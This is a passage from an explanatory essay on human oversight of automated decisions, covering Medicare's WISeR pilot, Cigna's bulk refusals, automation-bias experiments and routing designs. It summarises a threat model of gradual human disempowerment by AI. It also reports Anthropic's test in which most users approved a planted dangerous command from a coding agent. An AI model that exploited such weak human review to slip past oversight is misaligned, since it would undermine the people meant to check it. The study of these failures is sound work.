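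*Refusal of Recovery* (2024), a Senate subcommittee report, found that the share of requests for care after a hospital stay that UnitedHealthcare refused rose from 10.9% in 2020 to 22.7% in 2022. The company was automating more of its reviews during this period, but the figures do not establish that nH Predict caused the increase or that the additional refusals were wrong.

The court has not ruled on whether the allegations are true. In February 2025 the judge dismissed several claims but let the plaintiffs argue that the insurer broke its contract, because its policy documents told patients that clinical staff and doctors would make these decisions. At that stage a judge assumes the plaintiffs' factual allegations are correct and decides only whether they would amount to a legal wrong. Potter reported in September 2026 that the case was still running and that UnitedHealth had been required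 to hand over internal information. Humana, another insurer that used the program, faces a similar suit.

### WISeR: a vendor's share of the refusals

Traditional Medicare has rarely required doctors to get approval before treating a patient. On 1 January 2026, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, began testing advance approval in six states under the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) model. The model covers more than a dozen procedures, including steroid injections in the spine and skin substitutes for wounds. Private technology companies use AI to help review the requests. If a doctor treats a patient without requesting approval first, the company reviews the bill before Medicare pays it.

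CMS's *WISeR Model Participant Guide* sets out how the companies earn their money. For each refusal that stands, a company receives

$$0.25 \times b\,(1-d) \times m$$

where $b$ is Medicare's average spending on that procedure in the area, $d$ is the share of such claims that Medicare already refused as medically unnecessary in 2025, and $m$ is a multiplier for quality. For bills that a company reviews after treatment, the actual amount saved replaces the average. An approval earns nothing.

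For a procedure that costs $4,000 on average and that Medicare previously refused 5% of the time, a company with a top quality score earns $950 for each refusal that stands. The worst possible score lowers the multiplier $m$ only to 0.90, so the company would still earn $855 per refusal. With 200 such refusals and a top score, it makes $190,000. If its score fell to the bottom, it would need only 23 more refusals to earn at least as much.

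CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology* describes several safeguards. A licensed clinician must review every refusal. Doctors can resubmit a request as often as they like and discuss it with a clinician at the company. The company loses its payment if a resubmission or appeal succeeds. CMS also audits decisions, and it can withhold payments from a company that performs badly or remove it from the pilot.

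The agency argues that these rules reward correct first decisions, because a company receives at most one payment per patient for a given procedure and pays to handle every resubmission. That is true of refusals that doctors contest. Suppose doctors get three-quarters of wrong refusals reversed. The company then keeps $950 for each of the rest, which averages about $240 per wrong refusal, minus the cost of the extra reviews. If those reviews cost $100, wrong refusals still pay better than approvals. The safeguard therefore depends on how persistently doctors contest wrong refusals, unless the audits catch the ones that doctors miss.

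Another rule requires companies to offer an exemption to doctors who submit at least ten requests and have 90% or more approved. Patients of exempt doctors no longer have to wait for approval. The exemption also saves companies reviewing work and costs them little, because they refuse few of these doctors' requests.

In May 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the federal government for Congress, examined who makes the decisions under WISeR. The contractors that normally process Medicare's bills still formally approve or refuse payment, but they must follow the technology companies' decisions. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the contractors have kept formal authority but lost real authority. GAO's *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026) points out that Medicare pays those contractors for the cost of their reviews, so they gain nothing from a refusal.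 GAO concluded that the change could affect the outcome of claims and that the government should have submitted it to Congress first. It also said the actual effects were still unclear.

The first months went badly. *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* (Hanson) describes letters in which CMS confronted four of the six companies. One had 459 cases waiting for a decision letter, some for as long as 23 days, when the limit was three. Another had sent no decision letters at all. CMS questioned a third company's pattern of refusals and threatened to withhold payment from a fourth, whose online portal was late. Two of the companies replied and largely blamed a rushed start. Cohen (2026) writes in *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare’s AI Prior Authorization Experiment* that about 1,000 pages of government records show widespread delays and refusals, and include reports of harm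 to patients. Cohen's organisation, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, sued to obtain the records.

Most of this is evidence of bad administration rather than of AI refusing care people needed. The letters don't show what happened to individual patients. The clearest figures Hanson cites come from an April survey of 16 hospitals in Washington state. Approval alone took four to eight weeks, whereas patients previously had the whole procedure within about two weeks. The state's hospital association ran the survey, and its members lose income when Medicare refuses to pay. Still, a delay that long harms someone in pain, even if Medicare eventually approves the procedure.

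WISeR was still running in early December 2026. A Senate attempt to repeal it failed by 46 votes to 50 along party lines in July, as Olsen (2026) reported in *Senate Republicans kill bid to end Medicare prior authorization pilot*. A House committee had approved a ban on funding it, but that bill stalled. The temporary law that funds the government expires on 11 December, so Congress will have another chance to stop the pilot.

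### Backlogs, fraud and inconsistent officials

The organisations in these cases had real problems to solve. Careful review takes time, and delays harm people too. A jobless person whose valid claim waits two months may fall behind on rent. The alternative to a machine is also not always a person reading the file. GAO notes that fewer than 1% of traditional Medicare claims had received a manual review, so Medicare was paying nearly all of them without anyone looking at the medical records.

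Some of that money goes to fraud and waste. According to CMS, Medicare's spending on skin substitutes rose from about $250 million in 2019 to more than $10 billion in 2024, an increase too large to be explained by patients having worse wounds. Abe Sutton, who directs the CMS office that runs WISeR, argues in Becker's Hospital Review's *CMS to add prior authorization for traditional Medicare services* that unnecessary procedures can also injure people. Officials who ignored such figures would be failing patients as well as taxpayers. *Medicare’s AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays* (Tahir, 2026) reports that federal officials state the same aims, but also that doctors and patients have complained about the pilot, with some calling it "horrendous".

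People also decide similar cases differently. In *Noise* (2021), Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein describe a test at an insurance company in which several employees independently assessed the same cases. The typical difference between two claims adjusters' estimates was 43% of their average. One adjuster might value a claim at $8,000 and another at $12,400. It therefore matters a great deal to the claimant which adjuster gets the file, and a machine would remove that element of chance.

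These are good reasons for automation, but not all of them justify automating refusals and accusations. Paying clear claims automatically shortens the queue, and the organisation has a strong reason to look for mistakes because it loses money on them. Mistaken accusations instead harm the people accused, who may be unable to answer them. Australia caused harm by treating averaged income as proof of overpayment. It could have used the average to decide which files an official should examine, since a large mismatch does make an overpayment more likely.

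Consistency is valuable only if the rule uses the right facts. Robodebt treated everyone with uneven earnings alike and made the same mistake hundreds of thousands of times. Inconsistent officials would have got some of those cases right.

### Will competition push people out of decisions?

If institutions gain from delegating and lose ground when they hold back, the process might continue well past the point where it serves people. Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues argue this in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). Their argument concerns AI that can eventually replace people in nearly every role, and it runs roughly as follows:

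1. Companies and governments serve people partly because they need them. Companies need workers and customers, while states need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, any of whom can refuse to cooperate.
2. As AI becomes cheaper and better than people in one role after another, institutions need people less.
3. An institution that keeps people in those roles anyway falls behind rivals that don't, so most will replace them even if their leaders would rather not.
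4. Each replacement is small and sensible by itself, but it removes some human influence. The effects also spread, since companies that no longer depend on workers can use their wealth to shape laws and public opinion.
5. People could therefore lose control over their institutions, perhaps permanently, without any AI having tried to take it from them.

The insurance example supports the third step on a small scale, because the careful insurer loses customers to the one that cuts its claims staff. WISeR is a real but weaker parallel. When CMS invited companies to apply, it noted that private Medicare plans already used AI in their reviews, so a public programme was adopting its private competitors' methods.

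The public cases fit the argument less well, because no rival was about to take over the welfare systems of Australia, Michigan or the Netherlands. Their governments wanted savings and had political reasons to look tough on fraud. Robodebt also raises doubts about the argument's first step, because a human in the role protects the public only if that person is willing to refuse, and some officials who had the power to object helped to conceal the problem instead.

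The main objection to *Gradual Disempowerment* is that people would see the danger and stop it. If AI systems do what their owners and users want, people can delegate to them without losing control, as they can when they hire a manager. Voters, shareholders and ministers could ask their own AI advisers where a policy would lead, and those advisers might help them reach agreements that people have failed to reach unaided. On this view, the hard problem is making AI systems reliably follow their users' wishes, and institutions could deal with the rest as they have dealt with child labour, pollution and other harms of competition.

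Kulveit and colleagues reply that seeing a danger doesn't give anyone the power to stop it alone. An excellent adviser may correctly tell an insurer's chief executive that the industry is cutting too many clerks, but also that the company will lose customers if it is the only one to keep its clerks. Preventing the cuts then requires a regulator or a law that binds all the insurers.

So the disagreement depends largely on whether the bodies that set such rules stay independent and responsive to people. In Australia, Michigan and the Netherlands, courts, journalists and legislators eventually forced a change. They could do so because they had not handed their own judgement to the system. The objection is strong while that remains true, but it would be much weaker if courts and legislatures, under the same pressure to save time and money, began to rely on similar machines to decide which complaints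 to hear.

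## Why a human reviewer often fails to catch the machine's mistakes

The obvious remedy for systems like Robodebt and MiDAS is to have a person check each decision before it takes effect. But staff did play a part in some of Michigan's fraud findings, and 44% of those were still wrong. Dutch officials reviewed flagged parents by hand without knowing why the model had flagged them. The argument for human review depends on several premises:

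1. The reviewer has the context that the machine lacks.
2. The reviewer has time to use it.
3. The reviewer can tell which cases need it.
4. The reviewer may overrule the machine.
5. The reviewer does not suffer for doing so.

If all of these conditions hold, the reviewer should catch most of the machine's mistakes. An organisation can give the reviewer permission to overrule the machine by adding a line to a job description, but the other conditions cost money or are hard to verify.

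### Ninety-six seconds a file

Suppose a reviewer at the insurer has to check 300 recommendations in an eight-hour day without a break. That leaves 96 seconds for each. If the machine is wrong 2% of the time, the reviewer has to find six mistakes among 294 sound recommendations.

A proper check, with time to read the covering note and call the plumber, might take ten minutes, so one reviewer could do 48 in an eight-hour day. If the reviewer picked those files at random, they would contain about one of the six mistakes. Checking all 300 files properly would take 50 hours, which is more than six reviewers could do in a day. An insurer that hires one reviewer has in effect decided that most files won't get a proper check.

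A hurried check can lead to more wrong decisions than no check. Suppose a machine makes about 300 sound recommendations and six mistaken ones in a day. If the reviewer catches half of the mistakes but also wrongly rejects 5% of the sound recommendations, the review corrects three errors and introduces about 15, leaving about 18 wrong decisions instead of six.

Time pressure may also affect how closely people follow bad advice. In a pathology experiment, *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) found automation bias in about 7% of cases. A countdown did not make the bias more frequent, but it moved participants' answers closer to the AI's wrong ones. There were few such cases, and a countdown differs from the pressure of a long queue of files.

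### Cigna's bulk refusals

At the American health insurer Cigna, a system called PXDX compares each test or procedure with a list of diagnoses for which Cigna considers it acceptable. When the patient's diagnosis isn't on the list, the system marks the claim for refusal and a company doctor signs. Cigna's doctors refused more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, according to internal records obtained by ProPublica and The Capitol Forum. One doctor refused 121,000 of them. A former Cigna doctor described the work as "click and submit" and said 50 claims took about ten seconds.

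At 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 refusals take 100 hours of doctors' time. Spending ten minutes on each would have taken 50,000 hours, which is full-time work for nearly 150 doctors over those two months.

The doctors had medical training and the formal authority to approve a claim, but former employees said the doctors did not see the patient's records. They would not have had time to read the records either, and Cigna measured their speed with a monthly scorecard showing how many of these cases they had cleared.

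In one case, a Cigna doctor refused coverage for a $350 blood test for Nick van Terheyden, whose own doctor suspected a lack of vitamin D. The test confirmed the deficiency. Van Terheyden, a physician himself, appealed, and a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because his records showed no earlier deficiency, although he could hardly have documented one without a test. Seven months after the test, an outside reviewer read the file and found the test justified, and Cigna paid. His case suggests that a second reviewer helps little if they apply the same rule as the first.

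Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said it had built the system to speed up payment of routine claims, and that it was "incorrect" to say its doctors could reject claims without examining them. It also pointed out that patients had already received the care before it refused to pay. The records don't show how many of the refusals were wrong. Many may have been correct under Cigna's policies, and a ten-minute review of every small claim could cost more than it saved. Those are reasons to let the machine decide openly, but they don't explain what the doctor's signature added.

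### Telling good advice from bad

Reviewers often miss mistakes even when they have the relevant facts in front of them. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people to check figures that an AI had supposedly copied from company reports on greenhouse gas emissions. The researchers had planted the errors. The screen showed the table containing the right answer, with the rules for choosing a figure below it.

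| Type of error | Share that reviewers caught |
|---|---|
| Misspelled figure, such as two digits confused | 82% |
| Right table, wrong year or category | About 77% |
| Figure that broke one of the printed rules | 31% |

These reviewers would catch about five of the insurer's six daily mistakes if all six were mistyped figures, but about two if catching them required applying a rule in the policy. The refusal of the kitchen claim is closer to the second kind of mistake, because "the policy does not cover slow leaks" is true but doesn't apply to a burst pipe.

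The reviewers spent an average of 54 seconds on wrong figures and 55 on right ones, so they weren't slowing down for the wrong ones. Conditions were favourable for finding errors, since four of the seven figures that counted towards the results were wrong, and people who find one mistake in every 50 files have less reason to stay alert.

Reviewers with a more negative view of AI were more accurate, mainly because they accepted fewer wrong figures, although they also rejected more right ones. As in other experiments, requiring extra work to correct the AI made people correct it less often.

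Expertise only partly protects reviewers from accepting a machine's mistakes. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an experiment by Dratsch and others in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms and were free to disagree with an AI's suggested ratings. The researchers made the suggestion deliberately wrong in 12 of 40 cases. Inexperienced radiologists gave the correct rating 79.7% of the time when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the rate fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

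Other experiments have found much weaker effects. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) studied people checking debt cases that a court may decide without hearing from the debtor. Reviewers tended to rely too much on wrong recommendations, but the differences were small. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared the American public with cadets at the US Military Academy. The public followed wrong advice in 9% of trials and the cadets in 3.9%, and both groups more often made the opposite mistake of rejecting correct advice. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that the size of automation bias seems to depend on the task, the interface and whether people have to answer for their decisions.

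So reviewers don't simply believe whatever the machine tells them. Their trouble is that they often accept and reject the wrong recommendations.

### What people approve for AI agents

Claude Code, Anthropic's language-model programming agent, can ask its user to approve a command before running it. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these requests but reject 39% of the plans the agent presents.

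A high approval rate doesn't by itself show that reviewers are careless, because a perfect reviewer would approve 97% of commands if 97% were harmless. Anthropic therefore ran a test with 1,053 paid testers, who knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, the company replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

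An automatic check blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers refused only six of the 116 it missed, so a human reviewing what the check let through would have caught about one in 20 of the remaining dangerous commands.

Anthropic was using these results to justify replacing permission requests with its automatic check, so it stood to benefit if the humans scored poorly. The testers also worked in an artificial environment, where a destructive command would not have destroyed anything of theirs, and people guarding their own files might do better. But outside the experiment, many users choose not to review. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips the requests. According to The Decoder, earlier figures from Anthropic showed new users let the agent proceed without asking in about 20% of sessions, and more experienced users did so more often.

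The gap between commands and plans is probably the most useful finding for other workplaces. A user sees a plan once, when it makes sense to think about the purpose of the work, but sees dozens of commands while the work is under way. The recommendations that reach a claims clerk at a rate of 300 a day are much more like commands.

### Free to overrule, and still biased

Some reviewers often overrule the machine but still fail to remove its worst fault. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether professionals would correct a discriminatory AI. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* reports their experiment with 1,411 people who worked in human resources or banking in Italy and Germany. Each chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs, for a job or a loan. The applicants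 were real people who had earlier done sums or played a game that measured trustworthiness, and the professionals earned more if they chose applicants who had done well.

About a third of the professionals decided alone. Another third saw grades from a "fair" AI, which ignored gender and nationality, and the rest saw grades from a "generic" AI, which strongly favoured men and somewhat favoured Germans. The researchers warned the last group that relying on this AI might lead them to discriminate. The screen also showed how many points each applicant gained or lost for gender.

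The professionals followed the discriminatory AI as often as the fair one. Those who decided alone slightly favoured women, while those who used the generic AI favoured men. The professionals rejected a lot of the AI's advice, but this did not remove the bias. Even when the AI clearly preferred one applicant, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, although most would have earned more by always following it.

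*BiasLab* (2026) describes a similar experiment in which people followed the AI far more. They chose the candidates a race-biased AI favoured up to 90% of the time, while people without an AI chose candidates of different races at equal rates.

Gaudeul and colleagues also interviewed 13 of their participants. When the interviewees' own view of fairness conflicted with their company's interests, they put the company first. They asked for clearer guidance on when to overrule an AI, and complained that they never learned how their decisions turned out. Such reviewers may hesitate to overrule an AI even without the penalties described earlier, because they don't know what their employer would count as a good reason.

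Loi and Spielkamp (2021), in *Towards Accountability in the Use of Artificial Intelligence for Public Administrations*, imagine a recruiter whose managers strongly encourage her to use a rating tool, don't train her in its limits and leave her little time to work without it. She is always free to ignore the rating, but she would do so more often if her managers changed her training, incentives and deadlines.

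### When the reviewer wants something else

A reviewer who is well informed, unhurried and free to disagree can still make decisions worse, because the reviewer may not want what the organisation wants. Xu (2024) proves this with a mathematical model in *Persuasion, Delegation, and Private Information in Algorithm-Assisted Decisions*. In the model, an algorithm makes a prediction, and the organisation either acts on it directly or passes the decision to a person who has some private information. That person reasons correctly but may require more or less certainty before acting than the organisation would.

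Suppose that wrong payments and wrong refusals do equal harm, so the insurer should pay any claim that is more than 50% likely to be valid. The clerk gets into more trouble for wrong payments than for wrong refusals, and therefore pays only when at least 80% sure that the claim is valid. Reading a file gives the clerk a good or bad impression of the claim, and this impression is accurate 80% of the time, so a good impression multiplies the odds that the claim is valid by $0.8/0.2 = 4$, and a bad one divides them by 4.

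Suppose the machine finds that a group of claims are each 90% likely to be valid, which is odds of 9 to 1. If the insurer pays them all, it is right 90% of the time. If the clerk reviews them, a bad impression lowers the odds to 9 to 4, or 69%. The insurer should still pay at 69%, but the clerk refuses. The clerk ends up following every impression, good or bad, and is right only 80% of the time, so adding the review doubles the error rate from 10% to 20%.

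Xu shows exactly when passing the decision to the person improves it. Let $p_{\text{bad}}$ and $p_{\text{good}}$ be what the person would believe after a bad and a good impression, and let $c_I$ and $c_C$ be the insurer's and the clerk's thresholds. The person adds value only if

$$p_{\text{bad}} < \min(c_I, c_C) \quad\text{and}\quad \max(c_I, c_C) < p_{\text{good}}$$

The insurer would have to agree with the clerk's decision after either impression. It doesn't, because $p_{\text{bad}}$ is 0.69, between the two thresholds of 0.5 and 0.8.

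A more informative machine can also do harm. Suppose 60% of claims are valid and the clerk has no machine. A good impression raises the clerk's estimate that a claim is valid to 86%, and the clerk pays. A bad impression lowers it to 27%, and the clerk refuses. The clerk is right 80% of the time. The insurer then buys a machine that sorts the claims into two equal piles, one 80% valid and the other 40% valid. In the weaker pile, even a good impression raises the estimate only to 73%, which is too low for the clerk to pay. The clerk therefore refuses every claim in that pile and is right 60% of the time. In the stronger pile the clerk is still right 80% of the time, so overall accuracy falls from 80% to 70%.

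Letting the machine decide wouldn't fix this, because paying every claim in the stronger pile and refusing every claim in the weaker one would also be right 70% of the time. The insurer would do better to hide the machine's output from the clerk. A clerk who shared the insurer's 50% threshold would still have been right 80% of the time.

Such cases exist whenever the two thresholds differ and the person's information is imperfect. The proof doesn't show how common they are, and many human reviewers will still do more good than harm. It does show that, to judge a review stage, an insurer needs to know both whether the reviewer knows something useful and which errors the reviewer is afraid of.

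### Forty-one policies

Governments have nevertheless made human review their main answer to the risks of algorithms. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) covers 41 laws, proposals, guidance documents and manuals from around the world. Of these, 20 restricted decisions made "solely" by automated means, 14 stressed that officials must keep their discretion, and 7 called for "meaningful" human involvement.

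Green argues that none of these approaches protects people reliably. A ban on solely automated decisions encourages agencies to add a person who simply signs off on them. Giving reviewers discretion often makes things worse, as it did with the bail judges described earlier. The policies that require meaningful review don't define it precisely, and the measures they suggest often fail. For example, they call for reviewers to understand how the algorithm reached its answer, but in several experiments, explanations made people trust wrong answers more.

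He also finds a contradiction in a 2016 ruling by Wisconsin's Supreme Court. The court allowed judges to consider a defendant's computer-generated risk score at sentencing, as long as it did not determine the sentence. It upheld one man's sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. But a score is useful only if it sometimes changes a sentence, and then it must be good enough to justify the change. Letting judges ignore the score doesn't show that it is useful or good enough.

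On this view, the promise of review also makes a bad system easier to adopt. Detroit police arrested a Black man after facial recognition software matched him to a crime he had not committed. The police chief blamed a sloppy investigation and insisted the software had not failed, though he had acknowledged that it was wrong 96% of the time. If a detective has to filter out that many false matches, some will get through, and the people who bought the software can blame the detective.

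Green concludes that an agency should improve or stop using an algorithm that it doesn't trust or that ignores a factor essential to the decision. This is persuasive for software that is usually wrong, but too strict for a system that decides most cases well and lacks a decisive fact in a few, because no system or rulebook takes account of every fact that might matter. In those few cases, somebody still has to notice the missing fact. Green's evidence also comes from before 2022, and he accepts that better designs might help. The more recent experiments give mixed results on how often people defer to wrong advice, but none of them supports relying on an unaided reviewer as the main safeguard.

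### Would a signature in seconds satisfy the law?

The legal rules differ in how much they require of the person who signs. They are worded below as Green, Xu and ProPublica quote or describe them.

| Rule | What it requires | Would a signature given in seconds do? |
|---|---|---|
| EU General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), Article 22 | No significant decision "based solely on automated processing", with exceptions | Perhaps on the bare wording, but not as regulators have read it |
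| Canada's directive on federal agencies' automated decisions | A human makes the final decision when the impact is high | On the bare wording, yes |
| Washington State's law on facial recognition | "Meaningful human review" of high-impact government decisions | Probably not, but the law doesn't define "meaningful" |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 (as proposed in 2021) | High-risk systems that people can effectively oversee | It is hard to call that effective oversight, but this wording concerns how the system is designed |
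| California's insurance regulations | A "thorough, fair and objective investigation" of each claim | Very unlikely |

Regulators have tried to close an obvious gap in the GDPR's wording. In 2018 a group of European data protection authorities wrote that human involvement must be more than "a token gesture", and that the reviewer must consider all the relevant information and have the authority and competence to change the decision. The UK's data protection regulator took the same position in 2020, warning that a decision still falls under Article 22 if a person has merely "rubberstamped" it. That UK guidance predates the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, so it may not reflect current British law. The EU's Court of Justice has also linked human intervention to the fairness of automated decisions, in its SCHUFA ruling among others, and a reviewer who signs off without reading the file does not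 make a decision fairer.

Both sets of guidance also treat constant agreement with the machine as a warning sign. But the bail study found that counting overrides doesn't show whether they were good. An inspector would learn more by checking how long the reviewer spent on each file and asking them to explain a few decisions.

Article 22 of the GDPR applies only when a decision is solely automated, so an organisation benefits legally if it can show that a human was involved. Many laws modelled on it let people ask for a human to intervene afterwards, but Green notes that this relies on a request from someone the decision has already harmed, who may not know the right exists.

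Article 14 of the AI Act provides for human oversight to reduce risks to fundamental rights, and the Act counts recruitment software as high-risk. Xu interprets the article as requiring the organisation always to pass the decision to a person. If so, the organisation could not act directly on the prediction, which was the better choice for the claims that were 90% likely to be valid. A law may still be right to require a person for other reasons, such as dignity or the right to a hearing, even if this leads to some additional errors.

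The legality of Cigna's system is uncertain. Many American states require a company doctor to review a claim before the insurer rejects it on medical grounds. A former Cigna official told ProPublica that colleagues had suspected the idea fell into "a legal gray zone", but that the company's lawyers had approved it. Maryland's insurance regulator said that doctors who were "truly rubber-stamping" the software's output would struggle to comply with state law. A former insurance commissioner of California thought the practice warranted an investigation.

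### What a weak check is still worth

A defender of human review can reply that an imperfect check is better than none, because it catches some mistakes, discourages others, and leaves someone accountable for the result.

There is evidence that reviewers catch some mistakes. In a study Green cites, staff at a child-protection office in Pennsylvania overrode many of an algorithm's errors. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) found that recruiters who reviewed an AI's suggested candidates made shortlists that were fairer to women and men than the AI's own. On its measure of gender fairness, where higher is better, the AI scored at most 0.70 and the recruiters' selections from its suggestions scored 0.79. The results were fairer still when recruiters searched by hand after seeing the suggestions. These recruiters did more than accept or refuse a single recommendation, which may explain why they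 did better than the professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment.

A reviewer who corrects some errors can still lower accuracy by adding others. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on judges and algorithms, describes an experiment in which people with an algorithm's advice made better predictions than people without it, but significantly worse predictions than the algorithm alone. Comparing the advised people only with unaided people would make the arrangement look like a success and hide the fact that they did worse than the algorithm.

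A better argument for requiring human review is that it deters refusals by making them expensive, regardless of how many errors the reviewers catch. Before Cigna introduced PXDX, a nurse and then a doctor looked at a claim before the company refused it on medical grounds. Former executives said this could cost a few hundred dollars, so it was cheaper to pay small claims. Patients lost that protection once doctors could sign refusals in bulk. In 2014 Cigna considered adding a test for nerve damage to the PXDX list. It estimated that it would refuse 17,800 claims a year that it had previously paid, saving about $2.4 million, or roughly $135 per claim, which is less than a full review could cost.

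Requiring human review discourages careless refusals only if the reviewer has to spend significant time on each one. An automated system that needs ten minutes of a doctor's time to refuse a claim will refuse far fewer claims than one that needs 1.2 seconds.

The claim that review keeps someone answerable is weaker. Loi and Spielkamp point out that accountability requires a person who can give the real reasons for the decision, as well as be punished for it. Their imaginary recruiter can honestly say that she used the software's rating because she had no time to do anything else, but the rejected applicant still doesn't learn why the software gave that rating or whether it was suitable for the job.

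*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* offers two tests of whether a person is really in control. The system must respond to that person's reasons, and someone must be able to trace its behaviour back to a human who understood it and could influence it. A doctor who signs 50 refusals in ten seconds fails both tests. The executives who compiled the list of diagnoses, set the pace and estimated that only 5% of patients would appeal come much closer to passing, although their names were not on the letters.

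## Oversight arrangements that reduce the harm

A reviewer who has to check 300 recommendations in a day can check few of them properly. Sending the reviewer only the doubtful ones leaves time for each, and is one of several ways to make human oversight work. Others deal with advice that sways the reviewer, errors that nobody discovers, and managers who can't tell a good override from a bad one.

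### Sending the right files to the clerk

*Selective routing* sends some cases to the machine and others to a person, using a rule or signal the organisation sets in advance. It addresses the machine's weakness on unusual cases and the reviewer's lack of time.

At the claims desk, 5% of claims are unusual. Suppose a signal flags 80% of those and wrongly flags 5% of ordinary claims. The clerk decides the flagged claims and the machine decides the rest, at the same costs as before:

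| Group of claims | Share of all claims | Who decides | Cost per claim in the group | Contribution to the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unusual, flagged | 0.05 × 0.80 = 4% | Clerk | $230 | $9.20 |
| Unusual, missed | 0.05 × 0.20 = 1% | Machine | $600 | $6.00 |
| Ordinary, flagged | 0.95 × 0.05 = 4.75% | Clerk | $90 | $4.28 |
| Ordinary, not flagged | 0.95 × 0.95 = 90.25% | Machine | $20 | $18.05 |

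The total cost is about $37.50 per claim, compared with $49 if the machine decides everything and $97 if the clerk does. The clerk handles about 26 of the 300 claims, which leaves time for a ten-minute check of each. Someone with an unusual claim now has a 28% chance of a wrong decision instead of 60%.

If the signal flags a share $s$ of unusual claims and a share $f$ of ordinary ones, the cost per claim in dollars is

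$$49 - 18.5\,s + 66.5\,f$$

because sending an unusual claim to the clerk saves $370 and sending an ordinary one wastes $70. A signal that catches 80% of unusual claims is therefore worth using as long as it wrongly flags fewer than about 22% of ordinary ones.

That limit assumes the clerk reads what arrives. The clerk in the earlier example, who bore all the effort of checking but only a fifth of the error cost, signed everything unread when fewer than 43% of claims were unusual. In the flagged pile, 46% are unusual, so the same clerk on the same pay would find checking barely worthwhile. If the signal wrongly flagged 10% of ordinary claims instead of 5%, only 30% of the pile would be unusual, and the clerk would go back to signing unread.

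Good signals for which claims need human review are hard to find. The machine's confidence score can't account for facts the machine lacks. The kitchen-floor refusal, for example, had a score of 0.87. An insurer could instead flag claims that include a handwritten note, involve a large sum, or come from a claimant who disputes the stated reason.

Overall accuracy is a poor guide to how much review a machine needs. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a test of two AI systems whose unaided accuracy differed by only 0.3 points. To reach the same 76% reliability, one needed 39.2% human review and the other 29.6%.

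### Two trials in breast screening

The largest field test of routing comes from Sweden, where two radiologists normally read every screening mammogram. The MASAI trial randomly assigned almost 106,000 women to either this standard reading or a system in which an AI first gave each examination a risk score. Two radiologists then read the examinations with the highest score, and one read the rest. The AI also marked suspicious areas on the images. According to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*, using the AI cut the radiologists' reading work by 44%.

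The final results cover *interval cancers*, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next round. They are the best available count of what screening missed. Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, reported these figures:

| | AI routing | Two readers for everyone |
|---|---|---|
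| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers that screening caught | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer whom screening cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The researchers decided beforehand to call AI routing no worse if its rate of interval cancers was at most 20% higher. The 95% interval ran from 35% lower to 18% higher, so AI routing narrowly passed. Lund University highlights a 12% fall in interval cancers, from 93 to 82, which could easily be chance ($p = 0.41$). The rise in the share of cancers caught is better supported ($p = 0.031$).

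At least one radiologist still looked at every image in MASAI, so the trial tested using AI to decide which images got a second reader, not leaving cases to the machine. It also can't separate the benefit of that routing from the benefit of the AI's marks on the images.

OncoDaily's *AI-Based Triage and Decision Support in Mammography and Digital Tomosynthesis* describes a trial in Córdoba, Spain, in which an AI cleared the low-risk examinations with no human reading, and two radiologists with AI support read the others. Separately, two radiologists without AI read all 31,301 women's examinations, so the researchers could compare both methods on the same women.

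The AI cleared 19,917 examinations, which reduced reading by 63.6%. The AI method found 228 cancers, compared with 198 for the standard method. It recalled more women for further tests, 5.5% against 4.8%, and so failed the trial's requirement on recalls. The AI missed 11 cancers in the examinations it cleared, or about one in every 1,800 examinations. The researchers know about those 11 only because radiologists had read the same images for the comparison. The results do not include cancers that both methods missed.

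Both trials are strong evidence that routing can work when cases arrive in a standard form and later tests show the correct answer. An insurer should expect its routing signal to miss more cases, because a claims file may not contain as much of what its reader needs as a mammogram does.

### Deciding before seeing the advice

If a clerk sees the recommendation "refuse" before opening a file, it can shape how the clerk reads the file. In the mammogram experiment by Dratsch and others described earlier, wrong suggestions sharply lowered even experienced radiologists' accuracy. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that the experimenters first showed ten correct suggestions to establish the system's credibility, much as a good machine's correct suggestions would at work.

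One remedy is to hide the machine's recommendation until the clerk has recorded a decision. Researchers call this and similar designs *cognitive forcing*, because they interrupt automatic acceptance. The idea comes from medicine and aviation, where checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" serve the same purpose.

In the research that *AI Watchdog* (2026) summarises, cognitive forcing reduced automation bias in one-off decisions more reliably than explanations of the AI's advice did. Across five studies with 731 people, explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the answer took less effort than working it out alone. But in an experiment where 373 people judged psychiatric patients' risk of violence, three forcing designs failed, especially among participants who don't enjoy effortful thinking. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) cites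 earlier research in which the designs that most reduced over-reliance were often frustrating or cumbersome to users. A manager under pressure to clear a backlog may switch such a design off.

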